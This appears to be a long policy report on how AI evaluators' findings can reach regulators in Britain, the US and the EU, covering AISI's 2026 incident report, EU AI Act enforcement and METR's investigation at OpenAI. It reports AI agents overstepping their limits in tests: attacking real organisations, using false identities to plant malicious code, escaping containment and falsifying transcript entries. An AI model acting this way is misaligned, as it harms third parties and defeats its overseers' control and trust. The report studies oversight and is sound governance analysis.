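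President Biden's 2023 order on AI used the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War, to require developers of the largest models to report the results of their safety tests to the federal government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

No body in Britain could act solely because a model has been found to have a dangerous capability. The Joint Committee on Human Rights says that regulators cannot test AI systems before release or stop a release that poses unacceptable risks. Britain relies on existing regulators, and IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow* lists the Information Commissioner's Office, the Competition and Markets Authority and Ofcom among them. Each has strong powers in its own field, but a model's ability to break into a hardened network does not in itself involve misuse of personal data, abuse of a monopoly or a breach of the rules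 for online platforms. In 2025 the UK government set up a criminal misuse team within AISI to work with the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing, but the team's job is research.

### AISI's August 2026 report on its own test

An AISI finding from July 2026 shows these routes in use. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes an evaluation that compared two simulated networks in 122 runs of seven models. AISI had given the models internet access so they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse.

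In ten of the runs, AI agents took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations without AISI's approval. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, an agent used false identities to try to get malicious code into a public software project. The project's maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

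The behaviour began on 25 July. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system. Staff declared a security incident, stopped every related run and isolated the machines within about an hour. They then reviewed all 122 runs with automated scans and by hand.

Before publishing, AISI notified GitHub, the platform that hosted the software project. They worked together to remove what the agent had left behind and warn the users it had dealt with. AISI also contacted other affected parties, began investigating with Anthropic and OpenAI, and planned an independent review by METR. In its published account, AISI does not mention telling a regulator or the police.

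The public learned of the incident on Tuesday 4 August, a week after the alert (Reuters, *New report raises concerns over safeguards for advanced AI agents*, 2026). AISI published a summary and a technical report, which the law firm Pinsent Masons says is 35 pages long. AISI named the models, reported the number of runs and admitted its own mistakes. Its staff had not stated the rules on internet use or monitored the agents in real time. In some runs, a faulty prompt had also led an agent to conclude that it could not finish the task within the rules.

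These admissions make the report more credible but weaken it as evidence against a developer. Anthropic could blame the prompt, the open internet connection or the missing filters. AISI can partly answer this, because in some runs the agent misbehaved even though it had the instructions it needed to solve the task properly.

Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs, about 21%, and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of its 35, about 3%. But the nine runs were not independent, because later agents found and reused accounts and files that an earlier one had left online. The 21% rate is therefore weak evidence of how often Mythos 5 would take such actions elsewhere.

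It is also unclear whom an enforcement body would have acted against. Under Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990, prosecutors generally have to show that a person knew the access or interference was unauthorised. AISI's staff had started the agents but apparently did not expect them to attack anyone, and the developers had supplied the models without running the test. AISI held the best evidence and was also the most obvious suspect. It published anyway, but a small private evaluator might have followed its lawyers' advice and said much less. Such an evaluator would have had no protection like the immunity for pilots who report their own mistakes.

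In a follow-up post in September, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out similar attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. On 1 October it posted about security changes to its evaluations, and on 23 October it examined why Mythos 5 had behaved as it did.

The report doesn't seem to have ended AISI's access to OpenAI's models, since OpenAI later let it test GPT-6.2 Astra with the cyber safeguards off. The White House's request and the model's restriction to US organisations are enough to explain why Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 the month after the report, so that decision need not have been retaliation.

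### What to share with other countries

AISI and CAISI belong to an international network of similar institutes, most of which have much less access to the leading models. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, proposes that the two institutes share useful information with the network unless it might include a company's proprietary information, or a leak could advance capabilities research or threaten national security. In those cases, they should withhold it from the network for now, though they might still give it to a trusted ally. When it is unclear whether either condition applies, they should decide case by case.

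| Information | Share with the network? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Lessons on running an institute; research plans | Yes | Other institutes avoid repeating work |
| Standards for testing and for managing risk | Yes | Companies face fewer conflicting demands |
| Testing software | Yes | Other institutes can start testing sooner |
| Definitions of an AI incident | Yes | An international reporting system would need them |
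| Unfinished research on safety and testing | Case by case | It may contain ways to make models more capable |
| Risk estimates and forecasts | Case by case | They may show attackers which models are worth getting |
| Detailed test methods | Case by case | Attackers could use them to draw out the same abilities |
| Test results, after the model's release | Case by case | Developers may object to the level of detail |
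| Reports of cyber incidents at AI companies | No | They may reveal weaknesses that help someone steal a model |
| Test results, before the model's release | No | They could reach competitors or rival states |
| Access to unreleased models; model weights and other trade secrets | No | The same risks apply |

Thurnherr's main reason for withholding results is that companies supply information voluntarily. They may stop if an institute shares it too freely, and an institute without legal powers may not even know what to ask for. She expects the balance between sharing and withholding to change if governments gain the power to compel disclosure.

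The proposal deals sensibly with leaks, but neither of its two questions covers what a recipient might do with a finding. The network includes the European Union, whose AI Office can demand information from developers and fine them. A result that is harmless background for another research institute could be a lead for the AI Office. An institute that wanted to protect its access would therefore also need to ask whether the recipient can act against the developer and whether it has agreed to limits on doing so.

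The proposal also assumes that close allies are the safest people to tell. In September 2026 the White House gave its own agencies priority over Britain in access to new models, even though the two countries' institutes had promised in 2024 to share access.

### What developers promise to tell governments

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, promised to publish how they manage severe risks. They said they would share details too sensitive to publish with trusted parties such as their "home governments", as appropriate. Most leading developers are based in the United States, so Britain's AISI can't rely on this promise much.

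Individual companies' safety frameworks are a little more specific. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework defines critical capability levels, the points at which the company thinks a model could cause severe harm without further safeguards. If a model reaches one of these levels and poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, the company "aims" to share information with the appropriate authorities. Under the policy it followed until February 2026, Anthropic promised to notify the US government if a model needed more than the company's basic level of protection.

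In each case the developer runs the test and decides whether the result is bad enough to report. If a developer reports nothing, officials can't tell whether it found nothing or withheld a result. The promises also set no firm rules for what a government may do with the information. Anthropic's promise after the Fable 5 order to report significant bypasses has more force, because the Commerce Department can reimpose the controls.

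### The unpublished US testing framework

On 4 August 2026, the day AISI published its incident report, Axios reported that the White House would not publish its updated framework for voluntary testing of frontier models. Juan Londoño, an analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute, writes in Homeland Security Newswire's *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* that the public would not learn which companies the framework covers, what criteria officials use, which "trusted partners" get early access, or why a model passes or fails.

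Londoño accepts that officials should hide details that would help someone carry out a cyberattack. But he sees no reason to hide the definition of a covered model or the general criteria. Without them, outsiders cannot tell whether officials approved a model because it was safe or because its developer had friends in the White House. They have the same difficulty when officials act against a model, as they did with Fable 5.

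His distinction matches the one between a test's questions and its pass mark. Publishing the pass mark would not spoil the test, and would mostly tell everyone what the government considers dangerous. It might encourage a developer to aim just below that threshold, but the companies inside the framework presumably know it already.

Secret criteria would also be awkward to enforce. In *FCC v. Fox* (2012), the Supreme Court set aside orders against broadcasters because the regulator had not given them fair notice of what its rules prohibited. A company that had seen the framework could not easily make that complaint, but a judge would still have to see the criteria to decide whether the company had broken them. The framework is voluntary, but the problem could still arise later if officials responded to a bad result with export controls. Londoño also asks whether a company that makes a false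 safety claim would still be liable for the resulting damage if the government had approved its model.

### Voluntary access or compulsory testing?

Narayan defends the voluntary system on the grounds that it works. He told Reuters that Britain was the only country outside the United States with access to almost every frontier model from the major Western companies, and AISI often gets that access before release. A law can force a company to deliver a model, but forcing its engineers to explain where the safeguards are weak is harder. A developer has reason to answer each question narrowly and send a lawyer to the meeting if it expects a fine, and can be more open if it expects only a bug report.

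Testing methods may also be too immature to decide whether a company can sell its product. In 2024 AISI thought the science was too new for outside tests to certify a system as safe. The methods have improved since then, but the July incident showed that an experienced institute can still get a prompt wrong. These limits are a better argument against a legal pass mark than against compulsory access, because Parliament could require companies to submit models for testing without making release depend on the score.

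Critics answer that a review must have consequences to count as oversight. In *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, Hatheway (2026) writes that a system that depends on who runs a company is not a safety system. She also doubts that CAISI is independent, because it calls itself industry's "primary point of contact" in government. In Britain, the Commons business and science committee heard that companies use different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether their models meet them.

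That committee made the most detailed British proposal in November 2026, in a report called *Guardrails for Growth*. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, it wants a law in the next parliamentary session and a new regulator separate from AISI. The regulator could:

- require independent checks of developers' safety claims
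- pause high-risk training and testing
- delay or ban a model's release
- suspend a service whose risks nobody can control

The committee also wants legal powers to access models, compulsory reporting of incidents and near misses, and better protection for whistleblowers. Ministers would decide how much risk society should accept, using technical evidence from AISI, and the regulator would enforce their decision.

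Separating the two bodies could preserve some of the openness that developers now show AISI. Developers would still need to know what AISI may tell the regulator. They will treat a conversation with AISI as a conversation with the regulator if it can pass on everything, but if it can pass on nothing, the regulator may not know which models to look at. AISI could instead give the regulator only a lead, such as the name of a model and the type of risk, and the regulator could order its own test. That test would supply the evidence, so AISI could keep its methods and notes out of the case. If the law guaranteed access to models, the developer could not retaliate by refusing it.

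Parliament would also have to define what it wants tested. eWeek points out that testing a model alone differs from testing an agent with tools, passwords and network access. AISI's July incident came from a test of an agent, so a law that covered only tests of models alone might have missed it.

The British government has not committed to compulsory testing. Narayan said during the summer that ministers could legislate if voluntary arrangements stopped protecting the public. In September the Commons science committee asked him whether those arrangements were still enough after OpenAI's agents hacked the company Hugging Face in July, and what reporting duties applied to such incidents (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). In October he announced amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security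 Plans* quotes him as saying that they would include identifying and reporting serious AI incidents and near misses. Depending on whom they cover, the amendments could create Britain's first general duty to report incidents like the Hugging Face hack.

A private member's bill that Alex Sobel introduced in September would go further and ban artificial superintelligence, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026), but such bills rarely become law without government support. Prime Minister Andy Burnham told MPs on 30 November that developers should report incidents and let independent experts assess how they manage risks. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* reports that he hopes to get countries to agree on this at a summit in November 2027, and that he will chair a new cabinet committee on AI.

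Even a strong British law would have limits, because its main sanction would be to keep an untested model off the British market. Anthropic offered Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations, so there were no British sales to block. And if the US government forbade sending a model abroad, a company with its offices and most of its staff in the United States would have to choose which government to disobey.

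## The European Union's AI Office

The European Union already has most of the powers that the Commons business committee wants for Britain. Its AI Office can receive a warning about a model, demand the developer's records and run its own tests. It can also have the model restricted or the developer fined. The office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, which takes the formal decisions. These powers cover general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, and took effect on 2 August 2026 (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026).

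The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on companies whose models pose "systemic risk", which it presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. Under Article 55, these companies must test their models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents to the AI Office and protect the models from theft. An evaluator's finding will often matter because it suggests that a company neglected one of these duties.

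### The route from alert to fine

Only the scientific panel, a group of 60 independent experts, can issue the formal warning that the Act calls a qualified alert. An evaluator who is not on the panel has to persuade it to issue one. According to the European Commission, most of the experts work in universities, and all have signed a declaration of confidentiality. The panel also includes two co-founders of private evaluation organisations, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research and Adam Gleave of FAR.AI.

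Under the European Commission's *Article 90*, the panel needs "reason to suspect" either that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or that it meets the conditions for systemic risk. This is a low standard, closer to what a police officer needs to start asking questions than to what a court needs to convict. The alert must give its reasons and include:

- a contact at the company
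- the relevant facts and why the panel is worried about them
- anything else the panel considers relevant, including information it gathered itself

The panel doesn't have to name a source, attach a transcript or show that the company broke the law. But a majority of its members, 31 of 60, must vote for the alert under the rules in Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025). The vote should prevent one member with a grudge from starting an investigation, but it also means that dozens of people may read the finding, some of whom work in the same small field as its source. The AI Office then informs the AI Board, which represents the member states, and decides whether to use its own powers.

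The usual first step is a request for information under Article 91. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that each request must state its legal basis and purpose, identify the information required, set a deadline and warn of fines for a misleading answer. When the panel needs information for its own work, it can ask the Commission to send a request. Article 91 requests go only to the company that provides the model, so the Commission can't use them to get notes directly from an evaluator.

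If the answers are not enough, or if the AI Office wants to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 lets it test the model after consulting the Board. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August, sets out the details. The Commission can demand the same access the company's own staff have, including to the source code and the model's weights. It can also make the company switch off logs that would record the testers' questions. AISI also wants such logs switched off, but has to negotiate for this.

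Outside experts can run the test for the Commission. When the Commission checks their independence, it must consider any contract they have had with the company or another provider over at least the previous 12 months. This could exclude some of the best evaluators, who became good at testing models by working with AI companies. The company can object that an expert isn't independent or qualified, so it will presumably know who is testing its model.

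Article 93 lets the Commission tell a company to comply with the Act, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. To demand that a company reduce a risk, the Commission needs an Article 92 test that raises a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk. It does not need to prove that the company broke a rule, although ignoring the demand would be a violation. If its own test supports the finding, the AI Office can therefore act on a dangerous capability alone, which no British regulator can do. A company can also offer commitments, and the Commission can make them binding and take no further action.

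Article 94 gives companies procedural rights taken from EU product-safety law. Before imposing a measure, the Commission must state its exact grounds and normally give the company at least 10 working days to respond. In urgent cases it can act first, but must hear the company as soon as possible afterward. The regulation of July 2026 also allows an interim order keeping a model off the market if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and the Commission has found a prima facie violation. The US order against Fable 5 gave no reasons, so Anthropic would have had much more to base a challenge on in Europe.

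Article 101 of the EU's AI Act sets the maximum fine at 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The European Commission can fine a company only if it finds that the company intentionally or negligently broke the Act's rules, gave a misleading answer, ignored a measure the Commission requested, or refused access to a model. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

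The Commission has five years from the violation to impose a fine. Each investigative step restarts this period, up to a limit of ten years, not counting time spent in court. The Commission can therefore often wait to impose a fine until an evaluator has replaced a secret test.

### What protects the source

Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission, and everyone else involved in applying the Act, to keep what they learn confidential. It protects trade secrets, investigations and national security, among other things. Officials may request only the data they strictly need, and must delete it when they no longer need it. A secret test would probably count as a trade secret, so a journalist or a rival evaluator could not easily get it.

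Unlike the use limit that protects American pilots, Article 78 does not stop the Commission from using a confidential report to fine a company, provided it respects the company's right to answer. The Commission can also exchange confidential information with foreign regulators that have agreed to keep it secret. An evaluator willing to warn the Commission might not want the information to reach US regulators.

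The EU's Whistleblower Directive, which has covered the AI Act since 2 August 2026, also protects people who report violations. eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* explains that before then, they mostly had to rely on the AI Office's promise of confidentiality. The directive bans retaliation, including dismissal, blacklisting and the early cancellation of a contract. If a reporter suffers one of these, the employer has to prove it had another reason. The directive also overrides a confidentiality agreement if the reporter had reasonable grounds to think the disclosure was necessary to reveal a violation.

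Officials may not reveal a reporter's identity without consent unless the law requires it, for example to protect the rights of the defence in court. A reporter can reduce this risk by staying anonymous. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* describes a secure inbox that lets people send documents and answer follow-up questions without giving their names. The AI Office launched the tool in November 2025. According to eucrim, the Office should report back within three months, or six in exceptional cases.

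An outside evaluator under contract is probably covered, though not completely. The tool is open to people "professionally connected" to a provider, and the directive covers self-employed people and those who work for contractors. Someone at a firm that OpenAI hires to test a model could therefore report through the tool and claim the directive's protection. The directive also protects the organisation the reporter works for, so OpenAI would risk breaking the law if it cancelled the firm's contract because of the report.

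However, the directive covers reports of violations, so evidence of a dangerous capability is not enough by itself. The evaluator would also need reason to suspect a violation, for example that the company had failed to assess the risk or had misled the AI Office about it. It would be hard to show that a company retaliated by not inviting an evaluator to test its next model. The directive works through the national laws of EU countries, so a Californian evaluator dropped by a Californian client would probably have to rely on American whistleblower law.

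An evaluator with no connection to the company may not be able to use the whistleblower tool. The European Commission's *AI Act Complaints Tool* requires people to identify themselves. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, says a complaint must concern an AI system that the AI Office supervises directly, which seems to rule out complaints about a model alone. Companies that build products on a model can complain about its provider through a separate channel, which isn't anonymous either. Everyone else can write to the AI Office or to a member of the panel, but neither has to answer.

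Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the EU's voluntary code of practice. Under the code, companies agree not to retaliate, legally or technically, against independent evaluators for testing their models or publishing the results, as long as the evaluators follow certain rules, such as the company's policy on disclosing vulnerabilities.

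### What the company may see

A company that faces a fine has a right to know the case against it. The Commission first sends its preliminary findings, and the company then has at least 21 days to reply in no more than 50 pages. It can also ask to see the file. The European Commission's regulation divides access roughly as follows:

| Material | The company's own staff see | Its outside lawyers and experts see |
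|---|---|---|
| Documents mentioned in the preliminary findings | A version with confidential parts removed | The full version |
| Other documents obtained for the case | Normally nothing, but a redacted version if the outside advisers show that the defence needs it | The full version |
| Documents that would do too much harm even if only outside advisers saw them | A redacted version, if the preliminary findings mention them | A redacted version or nothing |
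| Internal papers of the Commission and the scientific panel | Nothing, unless the Commission needs them to prove the violation | The same |

A qualified alert belongs in the last row. It can stay a lead for as long as the Commission has other proof.

The company must name its outside lawyers and experts in advance, and they may not tell the company what they read. In competition cases, the Commission often uses a data room, a closed room where the advisers read the documents, usually without internet access. Officials check the advisers' notes for secrets before they leave. Because the EU rule also admits outside technical experts, the lawyers can get help without involving the company's engineers. But people skilled enough to find the flaws in an AI test often work for AI companies or would like to. An adviser who joins the company or one of its competitors within three years of the investigation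 must tell the Commission, but can still take the job.

An evaluator who volunteers a document for the proceedings agrees in advance that the Commission may disclose it on these terms. The evaluator can mark parts as confidential and supply a redacted version. If the Commission decides to disclose more, the evaluator gets at least a week's notice. Similarly, the Court of Justice held in *AKZO v Commission* (1986) that a company must have the chance to go to court before the Commission passes its secrets to a complainant.

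The European Commission failed to protect its source in a competition case against the Swiss drug company Hoffmann-La Roche. In 1973 Stanley Adams, a manager at Roche, told the Commission about the company's illegal practices in the vitamin market. During the investigation, the Commission gave Roche copies of documents that allowed the company to identify him. Swiss police arrested Adams at the border on New Year's Eve 1974, his wife killed herself while he was in custody, and a court convicted him of economic espionage. In *Adams v Commission* (1985), the Court of Justice ordered the Commission to pay half of his losses. It held Adams responsible for the other half, partly because he had not warned officials that the documents could identify him.

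The Commission can now ask the person who supplied a document to prepare the redacted version, which makes sense because that person often knows best which details would identify them. A whistleblower who never checks the anonymous inbox can't respond to such a request.

A closer parallel for evaluators is *BPB Industries v Commission* (1995), about a company that dominated the British plasterboard market. The Court of Justice accepted that the Commission could withhold from the company letters written by third parties who might suffer reprisals for cooperating, since they would come forward only if they could count on confidentiality. An evaluator that depends on a developer for access could make the same argument. The argument would work best when the Commission doesn't need the evaluator's letter to prove its case.

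If the AI Office bases a fine on the score from a secret test, it will probably have to let the company's outside experts examine the test itself. In 2013 the Commission blocked the American delivery company UPS from buying its Dutch rival TNT Express, relying partly on a statistical model of how prices would change. It had altered the model without showing UPS the final version, and the EU's courts annulled the decision for that reason, with the Court of Justice ruling in 2019.

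Poorly recorded informal contact can also weaken a case. In 2022 the EU's General Court annulled a €997 million fine on the chipmaker Qualcomm, partly because the Commission had not kept proper records of its meetings and calls with other companies. The duty to record interviews comes from competition law, but an AI company would surely ask for the same treatment. An official who hears an evaluator's warning by phone should therefore write it down, even though the note may later enter the case file.

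The system's greatest weakness is that the Commission decides what the company may see while also seeking to fine it. In an American trial, a judge has to approve any substitute for a secret document. EU competition cases have an oral hearing and a hearing officer, who is independent of the investigators and settles disputes over the file. The July regulation provides for neither. A company can complain to the courts, but usually only after the decision.

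### An imagined case

Suppose a Dutch firm tests a new model under contract with its developer, which has an annual turnover of €20 billion. Even with the safeguards on, the model helps the testers through a difficult step in growing a dangerous virus, and the firm puts this in a written report. The developer releases the model unchanged and tells the AI Office that outside testing found no serious risk. A biologist at the testing firm hears about this.

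The biologist now has evidence of a violation as well as a capability, so the directive protects her. She uses the whistleblower tool to tell the AI Office anonymously that the report exists. The office could act on this alone, but several members of the scientific panel have found the same weakness while testing the public version of the model. Thirty-five members vote for a qualified alert. The alert describes the panel's own results and doesn't mention the biologist, whom the members have never heard of.

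The AI Office sends the developer an Article 91 request for every outside evaluation of biological risks in the past year. It sends four other developers the same request so that this one can't infer that someone reported it. The developer can hand over the evaluation firm's report, which contradicts what it told the AI Office, or leave it out and risk a fine for an incomplete answer. It hands over the report. The Commission now has the finding from the developer and no longer needs to rely on the biologist. If the firm had given its warning only by phone, the AI Office might have had to ask her to come forward.

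The developer argues that the firm's test was unrealistic. The AI Office appoints outside experts, who write 20 new questions and run them with the developer's logging switched off. The model gives useful help on 14 of them. The Commission asks the developer to block such requests, hears its objections, and then makes the developer's promise to block them binding.

The Commission then opens proceedings over the false statement and the failure to reduce the risk. The developer's engineers see the experts' results with the questions blacked out. Its outside lawyers and a virologist they hired read the questions in a data room and show that six of the answers were in ordinary textbooks. The Commission drops those six and fines the developer €100 million, out of a possible €600 million.

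The developer never learns the biologist's name, but it knows which firm wrote the report and hires a different firm for its next model. If the first firm wants to claim retaliation, the biologist will first have to reveal that she made a report.

### What the AI Office has done since August 2026

The AI Office sent its first requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI providers. Mondaq's article gives the date as 29 August. Some of the requests covered copyright and training data, and the others covered security, outside evaluations and how companies monitor their models after release. TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją. "Istnieje ryzyko* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology,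 said the safety questions went to about 10 companies with the most advanced models. The safety questions came with guidance on how to carry out an outside evaluation.

The regulator may already have learned of evaluators' findings through these questions, because a company that answers honestly about its outside testing may have to say what the testers found.

OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July. Anthropic then reviewed more than 140,000 of its own test runs and found that its models had broken into the systems of three outside organisations, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*. By 9 October the Commission had asked both companies for information about these incidents, dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported. The Commission considered their voluntary disclosures insufficient, according to a Euronews report that Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026)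 summarises.

The scientific panel held a special meeting on 9 October about the incidents and contributed questions to the requests. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* says that the companies had to list every case in which a model escaped containment, say whether the EU was affected, and explain what they had changed. Uuk (2026) writes in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

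The Commission has not announced any qualified alert, so the panel seems to have influenced the investigation without using its formal power. Informal influence is quicker than an alert and involves no vote, but it makes it hard to tell whether an evaluator's finding played any part. The publicly known grounds for the questions are incidents that the companies disclosed themselves, so the route from an outside evaluator to a fine is still untested.

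It is also unclear whether the Act covers the incidents. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. Four members of the European Parliament argue that this leaves Europeans "unprotected" (The New Indian Express, *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*). A Commission official told reporters that the rules do not apply during testing but apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market, as the Commission believes happened with Hugging Face. Herbosch, who sits on the scientific panel, argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026) that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face incident but that companies may not have to report future ones.

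The Commission's reading is sensible for an agent that attacks somebody, but it helps less with an ordinary evaluation, because a model that shows a dangerous capability in a sealed test has not escaped or affected any market. If the courts read the exclusion broadly, the AI Office may have to wait until the model is released before it can act on the finding, even though the best use of the finding would have been to stop the release.

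The AI Office may also struggle to test the models itself. It has about 125 staff, and Brando Benifei, who led the Parliament's negotiations on the Act, says this is nowhere near enough. The New Indian Express reports that the EU needed months to get access to Anthropic's Mythos for testing after the US export-control order, and that an EU official admitted this could happen again. The Commission is building its own secure test environments, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). Like a British law on compulsory testing, they will be of little use if a developer keeps its model in the United States.

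The Commission was planning to open formal proceedings against both companies in December 2026 or January 2027, according to unnamed people quoted in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. They said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, which might get around the exclusion for testing. A Commission spokesperson said only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. Neither company can ask to see the file until the Commission has sent it preliminary findings.

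## Private evaluators working under contract with AI companies

Private organisations do much of the outside testing that the EU's AI Office asked companies about. METR, a Californian nonprofit, measures how much AI agents can do without human help and investigates cases in which they misbehave. Apollo Research looks for models that secretly work against their developers, and SecureBio tests models' biology capabilities. The company whose model is being tested decides whether these evaluators get access, what they see and, often, what they publish.

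Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". An evaluator said that outside testers often get just 10 to 14 days' notice before a model's release. METR takes no fees from AI companies and says donors committed about $71 million to it in the six months before mid-August 2026, but it still relies on the companies for access to unreleased models. It also uses their models for free, and has disclosed that this and its early access give it a reason to stay on good terms with them.

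### What the contracts allow

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from its contracts with evaluators, which cover these points:

- Ownership: the evaluator keeps the rights to its work, or OpenAI licenses the work back to it for noncommercial research.
- Confidentiality: the evaluator must keep secret what it learns about OpenAI's business and technology, its own results, and the terms of the contract.
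- Publication: OpenAI must approve any publication in writing. It says it checks for confidential information and factual errors.
- Time limits: in one excerpt, the duty of secrecy ends after two years, except for trade secrets.
- Legal demands: in the same excerpt, the evaluator may disclose what a law or court order requires, but must try to limit the disclosure and let OpenAI take part in the proceeding.

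Suppose an evaluator finds that an unreleased OpenAI model will help with a dangerous virus. The score and transcripts are confidential, so the evaluator needs OpenAI's permission to publish them. One excerpt lets researchers publish results from the version that OpenAI later releases publicly, so the evaluator might be able to repeat the test then. But that version may have safeguards that hide the capability. If OpenAI uses the model only internally, there is no public version to test.

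None of the excerpts allows an evaluator to volunteer a finding to a regulator, although the full contracts may. American law fills part of this gap. In *EEOC v. Astra USA* (1996), an appeals court stopped a drug company from enforcing settlements that barred employees from talking to a federal agency about sexual harassment. The court saw no reason to make the agency use subpoenas instead. A 2016 federal law also protects people, including contractors, from trade-secret liability if they tell an official a secret in confidence solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law.

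Both rules, like the EU's whistleblower directive, are most useful when someone may have broken the law. An evaluator that reported a dangerous capability without a suspected violation would take a larger legal risk.

Evaluators also set their own confidentiality rules. METR (2026) sorts its information into six levels of confidentiality and gives each unreleased model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda". Only the researchers on an evaluation can see the model's answers. METR tells its staff not to comment on AI companies based on non-public information, and warns them against betting in public prediction markets on subjects where they may have inside knowledge.

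Early in 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. Anthropic received a 26-page report, but only some of METR's staff received even a redacted copy (METR, 2026). Restricting access makes leaks less likely, but it also leaves fewer people at METR who could notice a finding that should be reported to an authority. The companies have some reason to insist on such precautions. In August, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen a key to its accounts for public models and later probed its systems, although it believes they got nothing sensitive.

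An evaluator can sometimes tell the public whether a company's redactions matter without revealing what was redacted. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, it read the full version and assessed whether the company's reasons for its redactions were sound. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, opens with a statement that, except where noted, the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions. A regulator can learn from such a statement whether a company has withheld anything worth requesting.

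### METR's investigation at OpenAI

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, OpenAI invited outsiders to study how the agents had behaved. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives an unusually full account of the terms. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. On 28 July, the day before the first visit, METR had published its view of how such investigations should work. METR thought a full investigation could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder.

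OpenAI set the dates that the investigation could cover, and the investigators agreed to answer only seven questions. They did not examine how training had produced the behaviour, whether the safeguards had worked, or whether OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes were adequate. A regulator deciding whether the company had been careless would want to know all of this.

The investigators interviewed nine OpenAI researchers in some depth and read about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' unedited reasoning. They also had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent each other. They could not run the main model involved, which OpenAI said was also unavailable to its own researchers. They had to ask OpenAI for data because they could not search its systems themselves.

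OpenAI first supplied about 80 transcripts, then about 200 more when the investigators asked for a wider selection. To find out how much was missing, the investigators picked 100 of the agents' messages at random and looked for the transcript each came from. Fifteen of the messages concerned Hugging Face, and the investigators could trace only three of them. OpenAI repeated the test on a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity. It then supplied a much larger set, and in a new sample of 100 messages the investigators traced 93 to the exact action that produced them.

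An enforcement body could use this check on records that a company hands over. It is especially useful because it doesn't rely on the company to be honest about what it left out, as long as the sample of messages is complete.

The investigators started their report on OpenAI's premises. On 1 August, OpenAI sent the unfinished draft and some supporting material to the investigators' own accounts, and they continued the work elsewhere. METR doesn't mention receiving the full set of transcripts, so it probably doesn't have them.

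OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, except a general description of the scope and terms. METR's private report quoted the agents' raw reasoning more than 100 times, but OpenAI allowed only 30 quotations in the public version, so METR paraphrased some of the others. After four rounds of comments or redactions, METR published its report on 26 August, the same day OpenAI published its own. METR says OpenAI removed nothing else important to METR's conclusions, except where the report notes it.

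METR also admits that its worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future affected its choices while drafting and while negotiating redactions, though it stands by its conclusions. The admission makes METR more credible, but in court a lawyer would ask which choices were affected.

OpenAI paid no fee but gave the investigators free use of its models, worth about $400,000. They needed this access because the transcripts were so long that AI agents had to do most of the reading. GPT-5.6 Sol, the model they used, had also run a small share of the agents in the attack, and METR found that it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reviewing. About 7% of the transcripts also contained entries that the attacking agents had falsified, apparently as small experiments.

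These problems would make the report hard to use as evidence on its own. It is much better as a lead, because a regulator can learn from it which records exist and what OpenAI's researchers might be able to explain. The US Senate has already used METR as a source, receiving written testimony about the incident from its president on 30 September.

### The OpenAI dismissals

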